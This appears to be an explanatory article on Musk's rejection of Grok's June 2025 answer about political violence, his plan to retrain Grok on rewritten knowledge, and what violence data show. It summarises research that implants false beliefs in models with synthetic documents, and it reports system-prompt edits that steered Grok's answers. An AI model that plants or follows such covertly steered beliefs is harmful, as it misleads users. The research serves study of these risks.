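# Musk's June 2025 rejection of Grok's answer on political violence, and the plan to retrain Grok on rewritten knowledge

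## What Grok said, how Musk replied and what Musk announced

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company xAI, which released the first version in November 2023. The name also refers to the family of large language models behind the chatbot. xAI has owned the social network X since March 2025. Musk's rocket company SpaceX has owned xAI since February 2026, and xAI now goes by another name. Any X user can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply, so people often use it to check a claim they have just read.

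Musk set up xAI as an alternative to chatbots he considered "woke". In an April 2023 interview that Social Media Today recalls, he accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of "training the AI to lie" by using human feedback to steer the model away from what the data would have led it to say. He promised that Grok would be "maximally truth-seeking". In June 2025 Grok gave an answer about political violence in the United States that Musk rejected as false, and within days he announced that Grok would rewrite human knowledge and that xAI would retrain Grok on the result. Musk discussed steering his model in public, but other companies discuss steering theirs too, the AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury says in Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale*.

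### The exchange of 17 June 2025

Early on Saturday 14 June 2025, a gunman in Minnesota shot dead Melissa Hortman, a Democratic state representative, and her husband Mark, and wounded the Democratic state senator John Hoffman and his wife Yvette. Within hours, before the public knew who the gunman was, Musk shared a post that blamed "the left" for the shootings and several other crimes. Axios' *MAGA voices spread falsehoods to link Minnesota shooter to Democrats* (2025) quotes the comment he added: "The far left is murderously violent."

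Police caught the suspect, Vance Boelter, the next day. According to FactCheck.org's *Lee, Others Spread Baseless Claims About Political Affiliation of Minnesota Gunman*, the elected officials on his target list were all Democrats, friends described him as conservative, and one said he had voted for Donald Trump. The only contrary sign was a set of flyers in his car for the anti-Trump "No Kings" protests on the day of the attack. State police feared the protests might have been a target. The acting US attorney thought it too speculative to name an ideology behind the attack. Meanwhile, an X user used Musk's phrase to ask Grok why the left was "so murderously violent". Grok replied that the claim "isn't backed by evidence".

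The exchange that Musk replied to took place on Tuesday 17 June. A pseudonymous political account, Gunther Eagleman, had posted that support for "the violent Democrat Party" had collapsed. Underneath, a user called @GrokChecker1 asked: "@grok since 2016 has the left or right been more violent?" Gizmodo's *Elon Says He's Working to 'Fix' Grok After AI Disagrees With Him* (2025) describes what followed and includes a screenshot. Grok answered that "data suggests right-wing political violence has been more frequent and deadly", citing examples such as the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and mass shootings like the one in El Paso in 2019. It added that left-wing violence was rising, especially during the protests of 2020, but was less lethal and often aimed at property. Grok cited Reuters and the GAO (the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress) for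 the claim that right-wing attacks made up most of the deadly incidents.

Grok's answer included caveats that biases in reporting "may skew perceptions" and that precise attribution "remains contentious due to varying definitions of violence". It also described both sides as contributing to a growing cycle of unrest. The caveat about definitions matters because any count of political violence depends on what the person counting accepts as political and as violent.

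Musk replied the same evening: "Major fail, as this is objectively false. Grok is parroting legacy media ..." He gave no figures and did not say whether he meant Grok's claim about how often right-wing attacks happen or its claim about how many people they kill. "Legacy media" is his usual term for established news organisations, and that part of his complaint had some basis, because one of the answer's two sources was a news agency.

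Another user then asked Grok whether it agreed with Musk. Its reply began, "I don't fully agree with Elon Musk's claim". This time Grok cited a study in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It gave 267 incidents and 91 deaths for right-wing violence since 2016, against 66 and 19 for left-wing violence. Serrano's *'Major Fail': Elon Musk Says He’s Fixing Grok After Chatbot Spews Answer* quotes more of the reply, including the line that the analysis rested on "academic and think tank data, not media narratives". That conflicts with the first answer, which had named Reuters. A chatbot's account of where an earlier answer came from is also generated text, so it should not be treated as a record of what the model drew on.

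Press accounts are inconsistent about the timing of the exchange and the sources Grok cited. The Independent's *Elon Musk calls Grok answer a ‘major fail’* puts the question on Wednesday morning and Musk's reply late on Tuesday, which is impossible in a single time zone but would make sense if the first time were British and the second American. Gizmodo dates its screenshot to 17 June, as does the source list in Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025), written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Gold's *Elon Musk isn’t happy with his AI chatbot*, written for CNN, says Grok cited government data from bodies such as the Department of Homeland Security, but the only government body named in either of Grok's replies is the GAO, in the first.

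Musk had complained about Grok's sources before. The A.V. Club's *Elon Musk continues to rage at his chatbot for citing facts* recalls that he wrote "This is embarrassing" in May, after Grok cited *The Atlantic* and the BBC and found "no evidence" that George Soros, Bill Gates and the Ford Foundation hijack federal grants. Grok had also made at least one clear error. The Daily Beast reports that on 8 June it told a user that a fabricated Musk post about the wife of a White House official had "likely existed", and Musk had to say it was fake.

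### From one answer to the whole corpus

By the end of that week, Grok had linked Phillip Buchanan, a conservative personality who posts as "Catturd", to right-wing extremism. When he objected, it cited Rolling Stone and Media Matters for America, a group that monitors conservative media. Musk told the chatbot "Your sourcing is terrible" and said only "a very dumb AI" would believe those two outlets, in a post that Al-Sibai quotes in *You Are Being Updated This Week*. He ended by promising an update within the week. *Elon Musk vows to update Grok*, a sympathetic account from the conservative outlet The Post Millennial, dates the post to Friday night, 20 June.

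Musk made the larger announcement the same evening in the United States. Some reports date it to 21 June, as does the copy embedded by LatestLY (2025). He wrote that xAI would use the reasoning abilities of Grok 3.5, the model then in development, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", filling in gaps and removing errors, and then "retrain on that". His stated reason was that there is "far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data". A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that a company trains first and adapts later, and the corpus is the body of text it learns from.

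Musk had remarked that Grok 3.5 should perhaps be called Grok 4, and on 27 June he announced that Grok 4 would be released just after 4 July. As the plan was worded, Grok 4 would do the rewriting and a later model would be trained on the rewritten text, though much of the coverage took Grok 4 to be the corrected model. Researchers call text that a model writes for training *synthetic data*. Musk proposed replacing the existing record with synthetic data, rather than the more modest step of adding it to that record.

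On 21 June Musk asked X users to "reply to this post with divisive facts for @Grok training", according to the copy of the post embedded in Neowin's *Musk disables Grok's text generation after 'anti-woke' chatbot praises Hitler* (2025). He then defined divisive facts as things that are "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Social Media Today counted more than 100,000 responses, though it misread the post as a request for facts that xAI would delete.

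Many of the replies were politically incorrect but untrue. Czopek picked out false claims that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Others denied the Holocaust. Weaponized Spaces' *Elon Musk Gives Antisemites a Chance to Rewrite History*, a newsletter essay, quotes one user who wrote that the Holocaust "never happened", and found that the most common form of denial was to claim that only about 271,000 Jews died. That figure comes from a document listing death certificates issued at 13 concentration camps. It omits people whom the Nazis shot, starved in ghettos or murdered at the killing centres without issuing a certificate. Historians estimate that five to six million Jews were killed.

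These examples come from writers who were looking for falsehoods, and none of them worked out what share of the 100,000 replies was false. Some replies may well have been true and unpopular, as Musk had asked. But his post did not explain how to tell these from the false ones, and readers of a public thread reward whatever they already like. Separating them therefore depended on xAI checking the replies afterwards, and Musk said nothing about how it would do that.

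### Where xAI could change an answer

A company that dislikes what its chatbot says can intervene at several points, which differ greatly in cost and speed. The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining, in which the model is trained on a huge amount of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of one). This training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The text is mostly unfiltered material from the internet, as the data ethicist Patrick Hall explains in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). If thousands of articles in it describe right-wing attacks as the deadlier kind, the model will tend to produce sentences that agree with them. To change that in pretraining, xAI would have to remove, rewrite or outweigh those articles and then train the model again, which takes a lot of time and money.

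Fine-tuning comes after pretraining and is much smaller. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, or has people or another program score its answers, and training slightly adjusts the weights to favour answers that score well. The model keeps most of what it learned from the corpus, but the way it answers changes. For example, telling the human scorers to mark down any answer that relies on a news agency could change a reply about political violence without changing the corpus.

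The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Changing it requires no training, and an employee can edit it in minutes. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond". The effects of an edit are also hard to foresee, because the model does not follow instructions the way an employee would. Hall points out that the model still predicts the next word, and the instruction becomes part of the text it predicts from.

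xAI had already learned this twice in 2025. In February users found that the prompt told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, the company's chief engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, and said that xAI had reversed the change and that Musk had no part in it, according to Fortune (2025). Then in May Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI put this down to an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt, promised tighter review of changes, and said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Publication helps outsiders, but only so far. xAI can alter Grok's behaviour on its own servers in other ways, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* observes,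 so a clean public prompt does not rule out a hidden change.

The sources that the chatbot looks up while answering come last. Grok has been able to search the web since November 2024, and a developer can rank some sites above others or exclude some entirely. A citation in a reply does not show whether the chatbot looked the source up. When Grok wrote "per reports like Reuters and GAO", it may have just retrieved those reports, or it may have been repeating an association learned in pretraining.

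Musk's posts are fairly specific about one of these four and vague about the rest. His post about the corpus concerns pretraining. He blamed the data that foundation models learn from and proposed to replace it. His call for divisive facts mentions only "training". A hundred thousand short statements would be a tiny part of a pretraining corpus, so fine-tuning seems the more likely use for them, though Musk never said so. His rebuke over Media Matters and Rolling Stone was about sources, but it is unclear whether he meant what Grok had learned from or what it had found by searching. None of these posts mentions the system prompt, which xAI rewrote within about two weeks.

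The prompt is also the easiest part for outsiders to check. When Grok 4 came out in July, xAI disclosed neither its training data nor its training methods, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Nobody outside the company could therefore establish whether a new corpus existed or compare it with the old one.

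## The case for rewriting the training data and the case against it

### Musk's argument for a corrected corpus

Musk blamed Grok's errors on its training data. The argument for correcting that data first is that correcting Grok's answers one at a time would leave that cause in place.

Musk had described parts of this idea in February 2025. ThePrint reports him saying that xAI had trained Grok 3 on a lot of synthetic data, and that the model rechecked its data for "logical consistency" and removed whatever "does not concord with reality". He gave his clearest account in September, on the All-In podcast. Telecomlive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* quotes the question he wants Grok to ask about a Wikipedia article: "What is true, partially true, false, or missing in this page?" Grok then rewrites the page accordingly. Musk said the same method would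 work for books, PDFs and websites.

Musk could have made a stronger argument about political violence. Suppose reporters readily name a motive when an attacker is right-wing, but tend to call a left-wing attacker disturbed or leave the motive open. Even if every article were accurate, a model trained on them would link political killing to the right more closely than the events warrant. Deleting errors would not fix this, but adding the missing information might, and Musk promised to do both. He gave no evidence that coverage is skewed this way, but research on training data supports a weaker version of the idea.

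Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training data of three open models and used two language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the pretraining samples were political. Every dataset had more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, with ratios between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. The researchers then had the three models respond to 239 policy statements from European voting-advice tools, and compared their positions on eight policy issues with those in their training documents. The correlation averaged 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match.

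That is good support for Musk's view of where a chatbot's politics come from, but weaker support for his remedy. Ceron and colleagues could examine the fine-tuning data of only one model, and they found a much larger skew in it, about 6.3 to one in the example answers. A company that rewrote its whole pretraining corpus but kept its fine-tuning data would leave the most skewed part unchanged. Ceron and colleagues also caution that a correlation does not show that changing the data would shift the model proportionally.

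Most tests of finished chatbots find a left-leaning slant. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025), an overview, describes a mild to strong left-leaning bias in most leading models on highly polarised topics. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 ordinary Americans on how 24 models answered 30 political questions. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that users saw this slant in nearly all the models on 18 of the 30 questions. In a later round, in the late summer of 2025, Grok was the most left-leaning of the major models, as Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture*.

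More recent tests conflict on which way Grok leans. In June 2026 The Washington Post found that it still leaned left more often than not, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. But the newspaper had limited the chatbots' answers to 30 words, and *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that almost no real user does that. A month earlier, Forum AI had asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Grok's biased answers mostly tilted right, while those of its three rivals tilted left, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Some of the conflict may come from xAI's changes to Grok. A New York Times test, summarised by FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), found that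 more than half of Grok's answers had already moved right by July 2025.

Most of this research concerns what governments ought to do, about the death penalty or migration for example, whereas Grok's answer on political violence was about what had happened. A chatbot can favour left-wing policies and still count killings correctly, so evidence of a political lean is only a reason to check the answer. If the complaint is about the lean, instructing the model to be neutral is a remedy that takes much less work than rewriting the training data. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that such an instruction significantly reduced the slant people perceived.

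Developers already train on large amounts of model-written text, so Musk's method is less unusual than it sounded. *KORMo* (2025), which describes an open Korean and English model, lists 3.46 trillion tokens, about 1 trillion of which another model generated from seed web pages. In *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), synthetic data is a routine part of a corpus of 8.2 trillion tokens. However, both teams used synthetic data alongside ordinary web text, not in place of it.

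### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, responded to Musk's announcement in a newsletter essay that month. He called the plan "Straight out of 1984", referring to George Orwell's novel, in which the ruling party alters old records to fit its current line. Marcus argued that Musk could not get Grok to agree with him, so he was going to "rewrite history to make it conform to his views".

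The essay partly corrects one Marcus wrote in February 2025. *Elon Musk's terrifying vision for AI* responded to a Grok answer that Musk had posted, a tirade against the news site The Information, and warned of an automated "Ministry of Truth". Nobody could reproduce that answer. By June, Marcus had concluded that it showed what Musk wanted from Grok and not how Grok behaved, since Grok 3 gave Marcus something much closer to the consensus view.

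Marcus thinks language models resemble one another because they need so much text that every developer takes whatever it can scrape, and "there is only one internet". Fine-tuning can make a model differ from the others, but he thinks it probably reduces accuracy, which leaves changing the data. The findings of Ceron and colleagues fit this explanation well. They chose three models whose training datasets do not overlap, and the political positions in those datasets still matched almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.96.

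Marcus grants that almost every model, Grok included, arguably has a slight liberal bias. He largely agrees with Musk on that point, but they disagree about whether the bias is an error and whether a model's owner should correct it.

Marcus expects Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta to try the same thing as Musk. He notes that China already requires models to follow the party line, and thinks the US government might pressure companies too. He fears that users will not notice. In February he had cited experiments in which biased autocomplete suggestions shifted people's attitudes, mostly without their knowledge and even when the researchers had warned them. Those experiments support his general worry about influence, but because they tested writing suggestions, they provide little evidence about the effects of a rewritten corpus.

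His argument about motive is weaker. Musk said he wanted to remove errors, and an anonymous source told Gold that Musk's advisers had warned him Grok "can't just be molded" to his own point of view, and that he understood this. But Musk had just declared an answer false without citing any figures, which is a bad sign for how he would settle the next dispute.

Marcus writes in a footnote that the internet has far too much text to correct by hand, and he expects it to be hard to automate the job in a way that satisfies Musk. He also suspects that a model trained on deliberately altered text would do worse on other benchmarks, which Musk might not want to accept. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told Gold that retraining would almost certainly make Grok worse because xAI would be "removing a lot of data and adding in a bias".

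### Who chooses the values

Some researchers think both sides wrongly assume that a model can be unbiased. "All models are 'aligned' to some set of ideals or preferences," Jeremy Blackburn, a computing professor at Binghamton University, told Czopek. People decide what goes into the training data and which answers to reward, and other people would decide differently. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* likewise concludes that developers cannot eliminate political bias entirely. On this view, neither the existing training data nor Musk's rewritten version could be neutral.

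Musk is also not the first to try a correction. According to Axios, Google and Meta appeared to compensate for a lack of diversity in their image data, and their models then drew Black founding fathers and racially diverse Nazis. An opinion piece in VentureBeat asks why the Silicon Valley figures who mocked Google for this said nothing about Musk's plan.

If some slant is unavoidable, the remaining questions are who chooses it and whether anyone else can see the choice. Rumman Chowdhury told Axios she was concerned that a few companies control these models and have incentives that may differ from their users'. She suggested treating powerful models somewhat like utilities. David Evan Harris, a lecturer at the University of California, Berkeley, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told Gold that this was the start of a long fight over whether AI systems must produce factual information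 or their makers may slant the answers. Hall wants the public to judge slant, because companies that use their own models to grade their models are judging their own work. Ceron and colleagues ask for documentation of what the training data contains, not for a balance of left and right. xAI did not disclose the training data for Grok 4, so it falls short of that request.

Even if all models carry values, not every disputed answer is a matter of values. Hall wants a model to lay out the main views when a question depends on competing values, and to answer plainly when the evidence is overwhelming. Whether to keep the death penalty is a question of values. Political violence raises both kinds of question. Deciding what counts as political takes judgement, but once someone has fixed the definition, the number of dead is a matter of fact.

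### What experiments with rewritten text have found

The most direct evidence that rewriting training data can make a model more accurate comes from *Kimi K2* (2025), the Kimi Team's technical report on a Chinese open-weight model. The team had a language model rephrase knowledge-rich text in varied styles and from different perspectives. They then trained an early version of Kimi K2 in three ways and tested it each time on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The model answered 23.76% of the questions correctly after ten passes over the original text, 27.39% after ten passes over a single rephrasing, and 28.94% after one pass over ten different rephrasings.

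Rephrasing helps a model learn facts by training it on the same facts in different words. To keep the facts the same, the Kimi Team checked that each new passage matched its source in meaning. If the source gives a wrong death toll, a faithful rewrite repeats it, and a corrected one would match the source less well. Musk's plan requires comparing the source with the world, which the team's check does not do. The team lists factual accuracy and hallucination (fluent invention) among the unsolved problems of extending the method to more kinds of text.

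This also narrows Marcus's doubt about scale to the work of checking facts. Developers can automate rewording, since the KORMo corpus contains a trillion tokens of model-written text. But a model can reword a page using only the page itself, while checking whether the page is true takes other evidence and far more computation. If a model generated just one token of checking for every token it read, checking a corpus the size of Kimi K2's would mean generating 15.5 trillion tokens.

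Other researchers have deliberately trained models on false text, and their results are relevant to what happens if the corrector is wrong. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a model write news articles, textbook passages and academic papers that treated each of 24 false claims as true. For each claim, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They call a belief deep if the model applies it to related tasks, maintains it when challenged and represents it internally much like real knowledge.

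By those measures, many of the false claims were deeply embedded. A model trained to treat 450°F as the normal temperature for baking cakes (the real figure is 350°F) would use it when asked to write code for a smart oven. Telling a model that its training had included something false, and that it should reason from first principles, lowered its belief only slightly. Models mostly stuck to the false claims through four rounds of argument with a second model, and they usually missed the error when asked to find what was wrong with a text containing the false claim.

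Slocum and colleagues also tested whether longer reasoning would help. In Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason at length, varying the amount of reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens had a negligible effect. Sometimes the model's reasoning compared the true baking temperature with the false one, and its answer was still the false one.

The method worked much less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. A false statement about which side has killed more people since 2016 would not have that weakness, because it resembles the invented but conceivable recent events that Slocum and colleagues implanted successfully. But they worked with isolated claims. A claim about political violence rests on hundreds of incidents, each with its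 own coverage, and someone would have to rewrite all of that coverage consistently.

Marcus hoped that falling benchmark scores might put Musk off, and one study has also partly tested whether scores would fall. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained 25 versions of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents supporting one false fact. Accuracy on three standard benchmarks (general knowledge, graduate-level science and school mathematics) stayed within the noise. But the models became worse at telling real things from made-up ones, such as Hogwarts or a river the researchers had invented, which the benchmarks do not measure. This suggests that Grok's scores might hold up even if retraining damaged the same ability, although rewriting the whole corpus would change far more text than adding one false fact.

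Models that learn mainly from the output of earlier models also risk what researchers call model collapse. A model reproduces common patterns more reliably than rare ones, so rare facts and minority accounts tend to drop out first. The next model also learns as fact anything the earlier one invented. Keeping plenty of human writing in the training data reduces the risk, and replacing the corpus, as Musk proposed, would remove that protection. It would also remove the record of disagreement on a subject like political violence. Ten articles may give different death tolls because they use different definitions, and a corrected corpus might keep only one toll.

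### A model corrects a passage on political violence

Suppose xAI gives the job of correcting the training data to a model much like the Grok of June 2025, with the view of political violence that Musk rejected. One passage it reads cites the death tolls from Grok's second reply, 91 for the right and 19 for the left, and concludes that right-wing violence has been ten times as deadly as left-wing violence.

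The model can find one mistake by reasoning alone. Dividing 91 by 19 gives about 4.8, so it changes "ten times" to "nearly five times". This improves the text, and a model could make millions of similar corrections.

Next the model has to check the two death tolls, which it can't work out by logic. It can only compare them with what it learned in training, from articles much like this passage. The figures match, so it marks them as true. Later it reaches an article claiming that the left has killed more people. That conflicts with what it learned, so it marks the claim as false and rewrites it. The corpus is now more uniform, and the next model will probably give the same answer with fewer caveats.

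Rewriting the corpus improves it if the view behind the changes is right, but if that view is wrong, the error becomes harder to correct because the text that contradicted it is gone. The model follows the same steps either way, so no one can tell from the result whether the view was right. Musk had seen this difficulty himself in January 2025, when he compared training on synthetic data to a model writing an essay and then grading it (Fortune, 2025).

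As Musk worded it, the plan would probably have entrenched the answer he objected to. To get a different result, xAI would have to instruct or fine-tune the correcting model to treat the claim as false. Marcus's charge is strongest in that case, because the judgment would come from whoever gave the model that instruction or training, and the model would only apply it across the corpus.

A reasoning model could still be useful if it could check claims against sources outside its training data. For political violence, those would be primary sources such as court files, police records and attackers' statements for each incident, rather than totals copied from one article to the next. With these records, the model could find double counting or a death that a dataset had missed.

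It would also need criteria, written down before the counting began, for whether to include foiled plots and property damage and how much evidence it takes to assign an attacker to a side. In the case of the Minnesota shootings, a rule based on the gunman's choice of targets adds two deaths to the right-wing total, while a rule that requires an established ideology adds none.

Finally, people who do not answer to xAI would have to review the changes, including some who expect to dislike the result. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) cites research showing that Wikipedia articles with more revisions are less biased. This is probably because many editors catch what a single editor misses. A model rewriting the corpus would lack that check because it is a single editor. Reviewers would need the original passages and a reason for each change, since the corrected text alone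 would not show what was replaced or why.

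## Whether Grok's answer on political violence was false

Grok claimed that right-wing violence since 2016 had been both more frequent and more deadly than left-wing violence. Either claim could be true without the other. Someone who counts every burned shopfront as political violence might find that the left was responsible for more incidents but the right killed far more people.

The best data for this period came out from September 2025 onwards, so neither Grok nor Musk could have used it in June. That data helps settle whether Grok's answer was true, but whether Musk had good grounds for rejecting the answer at the time depends on what researchers had already published.

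### What researchers had published by June 2025

The totals in Grok's second reply (267 right-wing incidents with 91 deaths, and 66 left-wing incidents with 19 deaths) are real, but Grok got the dates wrong. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) printed the same figures that April, from a CSIS database covering 2015 to early 2021. Grok therefore included 2015, which the user hadn't asked about, and missed the four most recent years, including the 2022 supermarket shooting in Buffalo, New York, in which a white supremacist killed ten people. Musk could fairly have objected to this, but he called the answer false before Grok gave these numbers.

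In 2024 the National Institute of Justice, a research agency within the US Justice Department, also found that right-wing extremists had killed 520 people since 1990 and left-wing extremists 78, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. PolitiFact says research before 2025 largely pointed to more right-wing violence over longer periods, but that there is no agreed count of attacks by either side.

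These counts had critics before Musk. In *The Devil's in the Details—or Is He?*, Allison (2021) accused CSIS and another think tank, New America, of serious missteps in compiling their data, but still ranked right-wing extremism as the main threat. Musk was therefore disagreeing with most of the published research as well as with Grok.

### Which side carried out more attacks

CSIS's *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025) covers almost exactly the period in Grok's answer, because its data end on 4 July 2025, 17 days after the exchange. CSIS defines terrorism as "the deliberate use or threat of premeditated violence by nonstate actors" meant to achieve political goals through a broad psychological impact. It counts both attacks and disrupted plots.

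CSIS's category of right-wing terrorism includes violence motivated by racial supremacy, opposition to abortion, misogyny or the belief that government is tyrannical. Its category of left-wing terrorism includes violence motivated by anti-capitalism, black nationalism, animal rights, anarchism or "anti-fascist" beliefs. CSIS classifies attacks on political opponents as right-wing or left-wing depending on whose agenda the attacker opposed.

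Under these rules, CSIS counted 41 left-wing incidents since 2016. Axios' *Study* (2025), a news report on the CSIS data, gives the matching right-wing count as 152, or about 3.7 for every left-wing incident.

Axios's count of 152 right-wing attacks may be too low. CSIS gives an average of 20 right-wing incidents a year from 2011 to 2024, which would make about 180 for the nine years from 2016. Axios calls both of its figures "attacks", but its left-wing figure of 41 includes disrupted plots, so Axios may have left plots out of the right-wing figure. If it did, the real gap between right-wing and left-wing incidents is wider.

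These totals also depend heavily on the rules for counting. CSIS once found 267 right-wing incidents in just over six years, and later found far fewer in nine and a half. It has refined its definitions, and CSIS's *U.S. Terrorism Incidents Dataset* (2026) says that figures from its earlier analyses may not be replicable. But the ratio of right-wing to left-wing incidents hardly changed, from 4.0 to one in the old figures to 3.7 to one in the new.

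### Which side killed more people

CSIS attributes 112 deaths to right-wing attackers and 13 to left-wing attackers, a ratio of 8.6 to one. It describes these as deaths "in the past decade", but they almost certainly cover the same period as the incidents. A full ten years would include the San Bernardino shooting of December 2015, which killed 14 people, and the CSIS figure of 82 deaths from jihadist attacks seems too low to include it. Just Security's *Correctly Assessing Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025) also dates the deaths from 2016 to mid-2025.

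Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute counts only murders, because people rarely disagree about whether someone has died. In the February 2026 edition of his study, right-wing attackers killed 363 people between 1975 and 2025, and left-wing attackers killed 68. The 1995 Oklahoma City bombing accounts for 168 of the 363 deaths. Without it, right-wing attackers killed 195 people, about 2.9 times as many as left-wing attackers.

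An earlier version, which the Cato Institute (2025) published just after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was murdered that September, had 391 right-wing and 65 left-wing deaths. Critics objected that some killers didn't belong on the list, and Nowrasteh accepted some of their objections. The revisions lowered the right-wing count and raised the left-wing count, as Musk's side would want, and the ratio fell from 6.0 to 5.3 to one. Nowrasteh also had three other people classify the killers independently, and the coders agreed 95.7% of the time. This suggests that they applied his definitions consistently, but the definitions themselves could still be wrong.

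Fifty-one years is a much longer period than Grok was asked about. *Individual Terrorist Motivations (2011–2025)*, Kriegman's critical reanalysis of the Cato data, lists each fatal attack and how Cato classified it. From the start of 2016 to 17 June 2025, the listed cases add up to 96 people killed in 24 right-wing attacks and 29 killed in 11 left-wing attacks. Right-wing attackers therefore killed 3.3 times as many people and carried out about twice as many fatal attacks. The difference in the number of attacks supports the frequency claim, regardless of whether plots or attacks on property are counted.

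Cato's left-wing total is more than double CSIS's, mainly because Cato assigns more killers to the left. For example, Cato counts the six people shot dead at a Christian school in Nashville in 2023, although the local police disagreed that the attack was political. It also counts the two Israeli embassy staff shot dead in Washington in May 2025, whose killer CSIS places in a separate "ethnonationalist" category.

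### What a broader definition would change

Musk's best argument is that terrorism is only part of political violence. The user had asked which side was "more violent", and in ordinary speech a riot or an arson attack is violent whether or not it meets a researcher's definition of terrorism. Byman and McCabe (2025) explain in *The Difficulty of Coding Terrorism* that their CSIS brief generally excludes riots as spontaneous, which removes most of the destruction during the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020. The brief also excludes most arson and other attacks that were not meant to kill or maim. These include more than 20 attacks on cars and facilities of Musk's company Tesla between January and April 2025, which CSIS treats as economic vandalism.

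CSIS makes exceptions to the rule for arson against religious buildings, abortion-related targets and political offices, reasoning that past violence over those issues makes a fire there an implicit threat to kill. It therefore counts a firebombing of an abortion clinic but usually not one of a Tesla showroom. Critics can reasonably question the basis for these exceptions, but they don't all favour one side, since they also bring in six left-wing firebombings of anti-abortion organisations in 2022 and an arson attack on the Republican Party's headquarters in New Mexico. Byman and McCabe concede that their choices are implicitly biased towards judging an attack's seriousness by its physical casualties.

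Reversing the frequency claim would require adding more than 111 left-wing incidents to the 41 and none to the right-wing count. The Tesla attacks would add a little over 20. The three attacks over Gaza in early 2025 that CSIS labels "ethnonationalist" could also be added, if opposition to Israel's war counts as a left-wing cause. The left-wing total would then be about 64, still some 88 short of a tie, and the gap would be larger if the true right-wing figure is nearer 180.

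The rest would have to come mostly from the 2020 unrest. Protesters and rioters damaged property in many cities that summer, so a rule that counted each fire or smashed building as a separate political incident might well put the left ahead. But the same rule would also add incidents on the right, including vandalism of mosques and synagogues, attacks on left-wing demonstrators, and each assault on a police officer at the Capitol on 6 January 2021, where CSIS counts only some elements of the attack. It would also require evidence that each person who started a fire in 2020 had a political aim, because some were simply looting. The result would therefore depend on how many separate incidents each riot was counted as.

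Counting attacks on property raises the number of deaths much less than the number of incidents, because the attackers often choose empty buildings at night. Of the 35 left-wing attacks in the CSIS data for the past decade, 20 mainly involved arson or incendiary devices. Ten of the 13 people killed were police officers ambushed by gunmen. The Tesla attacks add no deaths to either dataset.

Nowrasteh examined the 19 most prominent homicides during the 2020 riots and found that most of the dead were looters shot by police or property owners, or victims of ordinary crime. He therefore excludes them, as he excludes Ashli Babbitt, the rioter a police officer shot at the Capitol. Counting all 19 as left-wing killings would raise CSIS's total for the left from 13 to 32, compared with 112 for the right.

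### Attackers who are hard to classify

Critics also say that researchers wrongly classify some attackers as right-wing. *Liberals rely on skewed studies to claim right-wing violence is more common*, published in the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, faults both the Cato study and a widely shared count from the Anti-Defamation League. Kriegman makes this case in the most detail. The man who killed 23 people at a Walmart in El Paso in 2019 believed that Hispanic immigrants were invading Texas, but he also supported universal healthcare and wrote about environmental damage. The Buffalo gunman placed himself on the "mild-moderate authoritarian left". The man who killed eight people at massage businesses around Atlanta in 2021 said he wanted to remove a sexual temptation, which Kriegman regards as personal pathology and not politics.

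These are fair points about attackers with mixed views, and Byman and McCabe discuss the El Paso and Buffalo cases. They still classify both attacks as right-wing because white supremacy was the primary ideology. That seems correct, since each man chose his victims by ethnicity or race, not for their views on healthcare or the environment. The Atlanta case is more doubtful, although prosecutors in one county charged the killer with domestic terrorism.

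If the critics are right about all three, Cato's right-wing total falls by 41 deaths to 55, and adding the 19 riot homicides raises the left's from 29 to 48. The right is still ahead, even though every one of these choices favours Musk, several of them implausibly. To reverse the order, someone would also have to count the El Paso or Buffalo killings as left-wing.

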